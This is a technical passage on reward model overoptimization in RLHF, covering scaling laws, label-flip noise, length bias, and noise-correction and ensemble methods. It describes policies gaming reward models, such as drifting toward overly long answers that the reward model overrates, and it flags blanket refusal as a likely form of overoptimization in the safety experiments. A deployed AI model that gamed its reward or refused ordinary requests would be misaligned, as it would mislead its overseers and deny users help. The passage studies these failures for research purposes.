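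## Optimizing a policy against the reward model

A reward model can rank most held-out pairs correctly and still train a policy to produce bad responses. Held-out pairs contain ordinary responses, but optimization pushes the policy toward the highest-scoring responses, including those that score well only because the reward model is wrong. The harm from label noise therefore depends on whether the noise shrinks the scores, as random flips mostly do, or makes the wrong responses score highest.

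### Measuring overoptimization

People cannot judge every response at every stage of training, so researchers simulate their judgments. A large reward model, the gold model, stands in for true quality and labels the comparisons. Researchers train a smaller proxy model on those labels, then train the policy using only the proxy's scores. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton established this method in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They plotted the gold score against the policy's distance from its starting point and found that the score rose with the square root of the distance and then fell.

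The distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(π / π_ref) over the policy's own responses. Best-of-N is a simple way to vary it without training. A language model generates N responses, and the one with the highest proxy score is kept. The usual formula for the distance is log N − (N − 1)/N, which gives 1.8 for 16 responses and 8.0 for 8,192.

The 2022 study varied the number of comparisons but found no clean rule for its effect. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* proposes one. If the true rewards of responses are normally distributed with standard deviation s, the average gain in true reward is at most

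s √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the distance the policy may move, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The best of n draws from a normal distribution is roughly s√(2 log n) above the average. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt, so the labels cannot point to anything better than the best of those. A policy limited to distance K can in effect choose the best of about e^K responses. The distance a developer allows should therefore grow with the logarithm of the data. Doubling the number of comparisons justifies only about 0.7 more.

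The experiment used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. The proxies were trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, and best-of-N then chose among up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. For each proxy, the researchers recorded the highest gold score at any N. These peaks closely followed the square root of log M, with an R² of 0.992 for the smallest proxy. The peaks are the best scores the labels can support, and a developer without a gold model could not reliably reach them because they would not know which N gave the highest gold score.

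### The scaling law with noisy labels

For the noise test, the researchers used the simulated Bradley-Terry labels described earlier, 33.6% of which differed from the noiseless ones. The trend persisted, with an R² of 0.951 for the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy and 0.963 for the 1.7-billion-parameter proxy. The researchers did not repeat the test with the largest proxy.

The result rules out much faster growth, since a straight line in M had an R² of only about 0.5. Plain log M fit the smaller proxy's noisy results slightly better than the square root did, with an R² of 0.954, so the result does not establish the square-root form. R² also doesn't measure how much the noise reduced gold reward. Each fit has its own intercept and slope, so noise could lower every peak without changing R².

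The test included no slips, but the theory suggests that they would also do limited damage. Its proof ranks responses by the share of comparisons each one wins. A constant flip rate ε turns an expected share u into (1 − 2ε)u + ε, so the order stays the same but measuring it takes more comparisons. By Chowdhury and colleagues' analysis, 300,000 labels with 20% flipped are equivalent to 108,000 clean ones. This lowers log M from 12.6 to 11.6 and its square root by 4%, and the allowed distance should fall by about 1. This estimate combines two separate theories, and the experiment did not test it.

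The theorem also covers only how high the true reward peaks, not how it falls afterward. In the proof, the proxy scores each response by its average true reward across all the reward functions that the labels leave possible. Optimizing this proxy harder never lowers the expected true reward, but the same isn't guaranteed for a trained reward model.

### Flips make the policy more cautious

When a policy maximizes reward minus β times its distance from the starting model, the best policy is

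π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) e^(r(x, y) / β).

The optimal policy depends on the reward r and the penalty coefficient β only through the ratio r/β, so shrinking every reward by the same factor has the same effect as raising the penalty. Random label flips at rate ε multiply small reward gaps by about 1 − 2ε. At ε = 0.2 the factor is 0.6, so a fixed penalty acts about 1 / 0.6 = 1.67 times as strongly.

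Suppose two responses start out equally likely, clean labels give a reward gap of 0.5 between them, and β is 0.25. The policy would then choose the better response 88% of the time. Label flips reduce the gap to 0.30 and that rate to 77%. Correcting for the flips restores the 88%, but so would lowering β to about 0.15.

If the clean rewards are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and β = 0.5, the policy moves a distance of 2 and gains 2 in reward. If label flips shrink every reward gap to 0.6 of its size, the policy moves 0.72 and gains 1.2. Both results lie on the curve where moving a distance K gains √(2K) in reward, so the flips stop the policy earlier without sending it in a worse direction.

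Correction removes this unintended constraint on the policy. A developer who tuned β for an uncorrected reward model and then corrects the labels may optimize the policy past the point where true quality peaks, and conclude that correction did harm. If β was too high to begin with, the developer will credit correction with an improvement that lowering β would also have produced. A fair comparison requires retuning β for each reward model or comparing the policies at equal distances from the reference policy.

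Retuning β cannot exactly undo the effect of flips, because large gaps shrink more than small ones. At ε = 0.2, a clean gap of 4 becomes 1.3. Some training algorithms are also unaffected by the scale of the rewards. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in its usual form, compares several responses to the same prompt and divides their scores by the group's standard deviation, so halving every reward does not change these normalized scores.

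The shrinkage helps explain an older result about DPO. Gao and colleagues flipped labels from a gold model with 11 billion parameters and measured how often the trained policy beat its starting model. Below a flip rate of 30%, ten more percentage points of flips cost less than ten points of win rate. Above 40%, they cost 20 to 30. With a gold model that always prefers the better response, flips limit the fitted gap to log((1 − ε)/ε). At their setting of β = 0.5, a policy choosing between two equally likely responses would pick the better one with probability

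(1 − ε)² / [(1 − ε)² + ε²],

which is 0.99 at a flip rate of 10%, 0.94 at 20%, 0.84 at 30%, 0.69 at 40% and 0.50 at 50%. The losses grow in the same way, though less steeply than in the experiment.

Gao and colleagues also tried a stronger penalty as a defense against noise, but it generally didn't help and sometimes made the results worse. The formula predicts this, since flips already make the policy too cautious. Raising β to 1 at a flip rate of 30% would lower the 0.84 to 0.70. Gao and colleagues evaluated only the final policies, so their experiment doesn't show whether quality peaked earlier in training.

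### What a correct ranking guarantees

Best-of-N depends only on the order of the scores, so it picks the same response after any change that keeps that order, such as doubling every score. This makes it a useful test of correction, because any difference between the corrected and uncorrected reward models must come from how they rank responses.

For trained policies, Nishimori and colleagues prove that if a reward model ranks every pair of responses correctly, even with inaccurate reward values, the best policy under the penalized objective has a higher average true reward than the starting model. The theorem requires that the responses are not all equally good and that the starting model could produce any of them. It holds because the best policy multiplies each response's starting probability by e^(r/β), which gives better responses larger multipliers.

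If a reward model ranks all responses correctly, lowering β tilts the policy further toward better responses, so overoptimization can never occur. The theorem assumes this perfect ranking, so it doesn't apply to a reward model that ranks only 75% of pairs correctly. Optimizing against such a model will push the policy toward responses that the model wrongly ranks above better ones.

The theorem also does not establish how large the improvement is. Suppose three equally likely responses have true rewards of 0, 1 and 5, for an average of 2. With β = 1, optimizing against a reward model with the exact scores raises the average to 4.9. Scores of 0, 3 and 3.1 keep the order but raise the average only to 3.0, because the policy makes the second response almost as likely as the third. The sigmoid loss recovers only the ranking, so it guarantees some improvement but not a large one. Nishimori and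 colleagues also note that their guarantee assumes unlimited data.

A second theorem is meant to show when training produces the right ranking. It covers a broad family of losses, including the ordinary logistic loss, and requires most annotators to prefer the better response in every pair. Xing's example of uneven attention contradicts it for the logistic loss, because most annotators prefer A but the fitted scores put B first. The proof assumes that the score gap for each pair can be set independently, but one score per response cannot always produce all those gaps. The sigmoid loss avoids the problem because it only requires every gap to be large and have the right sign, which scores in the correct order can achieve.

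Even a constant flip rate can change the ranking when comparisons are sparse and reward gaps are large. Suppose responses D, C, B and A have true rewards of 0, 2, 4 and 6. People compare C with D, B with C, and A only with D. At a flip rate of ε = 0.2, each gap of 2 shrinks to 0.99 and the gap of 6 shrinks to 1.38. An uncorrected reward model therefore scores B at 1.97 and A at 1.38, and best-of-N would pick B instead of A. Forward correction with the right flip rate recovers the true scores. If the true rewards were 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5, the ranking would be correct even without correction.

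### Biases that a policy can exploit

Systematic bias in the labels can do more damage than random flips, because the policy can learn to write in the way the bias rewards. Let L be a response's length in hundreds of words, and suppose the response's true quality is −0.1(L − 3)², so that 300 words is ideal. The starting policy's response lengths are normally distributed with a mean of 300 words and a standard deviation of 100. Annotators like long answers, which adds 0.3L to the learned score, and they flip 20% of labels at random. The table compares a reward model corrected for the random flips with an uncorrected one, whose scores are 0.6 times as large.

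| Penalty β | Average length, uncorrected | Average length, corrected | Change in true quality, uncorrected | Change in true quality, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 316 | 325 | +0.008 | +0.010 |
| 0.2 | 356 | 375 | +0.006 | −0.006 |
| 0.1 | 382 | 400 | −0.012 | −0.033 |
| Near 0 | 450 | 450 | −0.125 | −0.125 |

True quality rises at first, because the policy stops writing extremely short or long answers. It then falls as the average length moves toward 450 words, where the learned score is highest. Correction leaves the peak at 450 words but makes the policy approach it faster, and at β = 0.2 this turns a small improvement in true quality into a small loss.

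Correcting with a single flip rate leaves the bias in place because it strengthens the majority preference. In the earlier example of a one-point bonus for length, assuming a 20% flip rate would raise the share favoring the longer, worse response from 62% to 70%.

Some reward models are structured to limit such biases. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) describes one that builds each score from 1,024 factors. The model multiplies each factor's strength in the response by a weight that all responses share, and neither can be negative. Training favors solutions with few active factors, on the theory that such a model will rely less on accidental features such as length. The model treats strengths and weights as uncertain but does not include a flip rate.

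The reward model BNRM showed a correlation of 0.123 between length and score on RM-Bench pairs in which the worse response was deliberately longer and better formatted, compared with 0.488 for an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model. But accuracy on these pairs rose only from 33.6% to about 36%, so BNRM still preferred the worse response almost two times in three.

Duan and colleagues also flipped 25% of the training labels at random. The table shows accuracy on held-out pairs from the same collection and on RewardBench after training on 40,000 comparisons.

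| Base model and test | Bradley-Terry, no added flips | Bradley-Terry, 25% flipped | BNRM, no added flips | BNRM, 25% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B, held-out | 68.8 | 66.0 | 74.2 | 71.8 |
| Gemma-2B, RewardBench | 64.5 | 61.1 | 72.5 | 67.6 |
| Gemma-2-2B, held-out | 74.5 | 71.2 | 77.2 | 74.6 |
| Gemma-2-2B, RewardBench | 75.7 | 67.5 | 79.7 | 80.6 |

BNRM was more accurate in every row, but mostly because it was already more accurate before the flips. On Gemma-2B, the flips reduced both methods' accuracy by similar amounts. BNRM was clearly more robust only in the last row. Duan and colleagues also trained BNRM with five times the baselines' learning rate, so its structure may not fully explain its higher accuracy.

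Duan and colleagues ran a best-of-N test that tracked true quality as optimization increased from 1 to 405 responses per prompt. With Gemma-2-2B, the ordinary reward model's chosen responses had the highest proxy scores but the lowest gold scores, while BNRM's choices had the highest gold scores. But they don't mention adding label flips in this test, so it provides little evidence about label noise. The gold model was also trained on the same collection of comparisons as the proxies, and may share some of their biases.

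BNRM's effect on the policy was measured only at the end of training. GPT-4.1 compared a Llama model trained with BNRM to its starting version, preferring the trained model in 50% of comparisons and the starting version in 22%, with the rest tied. Two human experts judged 50 pairs and preferred the trained model in 51% of their judgments and the starting version in 31%. A comparison with a policy trained with an ordinary reward model would have been a better test of BNRM, but neither evaluation included one.

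### Policies trained with corrected rewards

The strongest downstream results for noise correction come from CleanRM, which estimates two error rates for every response. Pan and colleagues trained reward models on PKU-SafeRLHF with label error rates that varied by response, then used the reward models to train two language models with GRPO. The table shows the share of responses to harmful prompts that a language model judged safe. HarmBench supplied 2,000 adversarial prompts, FFT tests toxicity, and DAN consists of jailbreak prompts that people posted online.

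| Reward model | Qwen3-8B, HarmBench | Qwen3-8B, FFT | Qwen3-8B, DAN | Llama-3.1-8B, HarmBench | Llama-3.1-8B, FFT | Llama-3.1-8B, DAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.665 | 0.287 | 0.595 | 0.522 | 0.399 | 0.463 |
| SelectiveRM | 0.727 | 0.432 | 0.661 | 0.648 | 0.544 | 0.531 |
| TrainRef | 0.749 | 0.443 | 0.678 | 0.667 | 0.559 | 0.540 |
| CleanRM | 0.794 | 0.515 | 0.750 | 0.696 | 0.582 | 0.575 |

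Policies improved more when their reward models were more accurate on clean labels. GRPO's scaling and the small penalty coefficient (0.001) make it unlikely that correction helped just by enlarging the rewards. Correction probably changed which of the four responses to each prompt scored highest, or by how much.

Gains were smaller in the original tests of SelectiveRM, which discards labels that conflict with those of similar responses. Pan and colleagues used it to raise Qwen2.5-7B's score from 0.727 to 0.745 on HarmBench, from 0.217 to 0.268 on FFT and from 0.658 to 0.684 on DAN. With 2,000 prompts, each HarmBench score has a standard error of about 0.01, so the HarmBench gain could be due to chance. LLaMA2-7B had little room to improve on HarmBench because it already scored 0.953 without correction.

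SelectiveRM raised the reward model's R² by similar amounts in both sets of tests, 0.13 in its own and 0.12 in CleanRM's. But the HarmBench gain for the Qwen policy was 0.018 in one and 0.062 in the other. The policy, the kind of noise and the judge all differed, so a better reward model doesn't produce a fixed gain for the policy.

Neither experiment can show whether correction delays overoptimization, because both stopped training after 20 updates and reported only the final scores. Pan and colleagues chose 20 updates to avoid overoptimization. Both experiments also used the same penalty for every reward model.

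The safety score would not detect excessive refusal, a likely form of overoptimization. The judge had instructions to count any refusal as safe, so a policy that refused every request would score 1. The reward models learned from ratings of how harmful a response was, which could encourage that behavior. A test that included harmless requests would show whether the policy became less helpful as its safety score rose.

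### Penalizing uncertain rewards

Another defense against overoptimization is to lower the scores of responses the reward model is unsure about. Coste, Anwar and colleagues proposed using an ensemble of reward models to do this in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023). A developer can subtract a multiple of the members' disagreement from their average score. This caution has theoretical support. As *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* recounts, Banghua Zhu, Michael Jordan and Jiantao Jiao (2023) proved that, if the data covers the relevant responses, a policy trained on deliberately pessimistic reward estimates can succeed where one trained on the best-fitting estimates fails.

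The penalty has to use epistemic uncertainty. Suppose two reward models both give response X a score of 1 and give response Y scores of 5 and −1. Y has the higher average, at 2, but the gap between its scores shows that its quality is uncertain. Subtracting half the standard deviation from each average leaves X at 1 and lowers Y to 0.5, so optimization favors X.

Penalizing uncertainty about the label would do the opposite. Both models predict that 73% of people would choose X over a response that scores 0. That prediction has an entropy of 0.84 bits, all of it aleatoric. For Y, the models predict 99% and 27%, with an average entropy of only 0.45 bits. Subtracting one point per bit would lower X's score to 0.16 and Y's to 1.55. The policy would then favor Y, whose high score may be a reward model error, over X, whose value is well known.

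Confusing label noise with the reward model's uncertainty does more harm when the rate of flipped labels varies. If annotators mislabel 18% of pairs that require fact-checking and 2% of easy ones, the labels for carefully qualified factual answers will look especially random. A penalty on that randomness would train the policy to write answers that are easy to judge, even where the reward model has enough labels to learn that harder-to-judge answers are better.

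Label flips increase epistemic uncertainty, but only because each label carries less information. For close pairs with 20% of labels flipped, the estimated reward gap, corrected for flips, has a standard error about 1.67 times as large as it would with the same number of clean labels. An ensemble can reflect this if each member is trained with a loss that accounts for flips. Each member should preferably be trained on a different sample of the comparisons, because members trained on identical labels may all memorize the same mistakes.

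The size of the penalty also needs retuning after correction. When flips shrink all scores to 0.6 of their size, the standard deviation between members shrinks by the same factor, but the variance shrinks to 0.36 of its original value. Correction therefore makes a penalty proportional to the variance 1.67 times as strong relative to the rewards.

Disagreement between ensemble members can't be used to detect a bias they all share. If the labelers prefer long answers, all the reward models trained on their labels will give long answers higher scores, and the disagreement penalty will leave those scores almost unchanged however far the policy shifts toward them.
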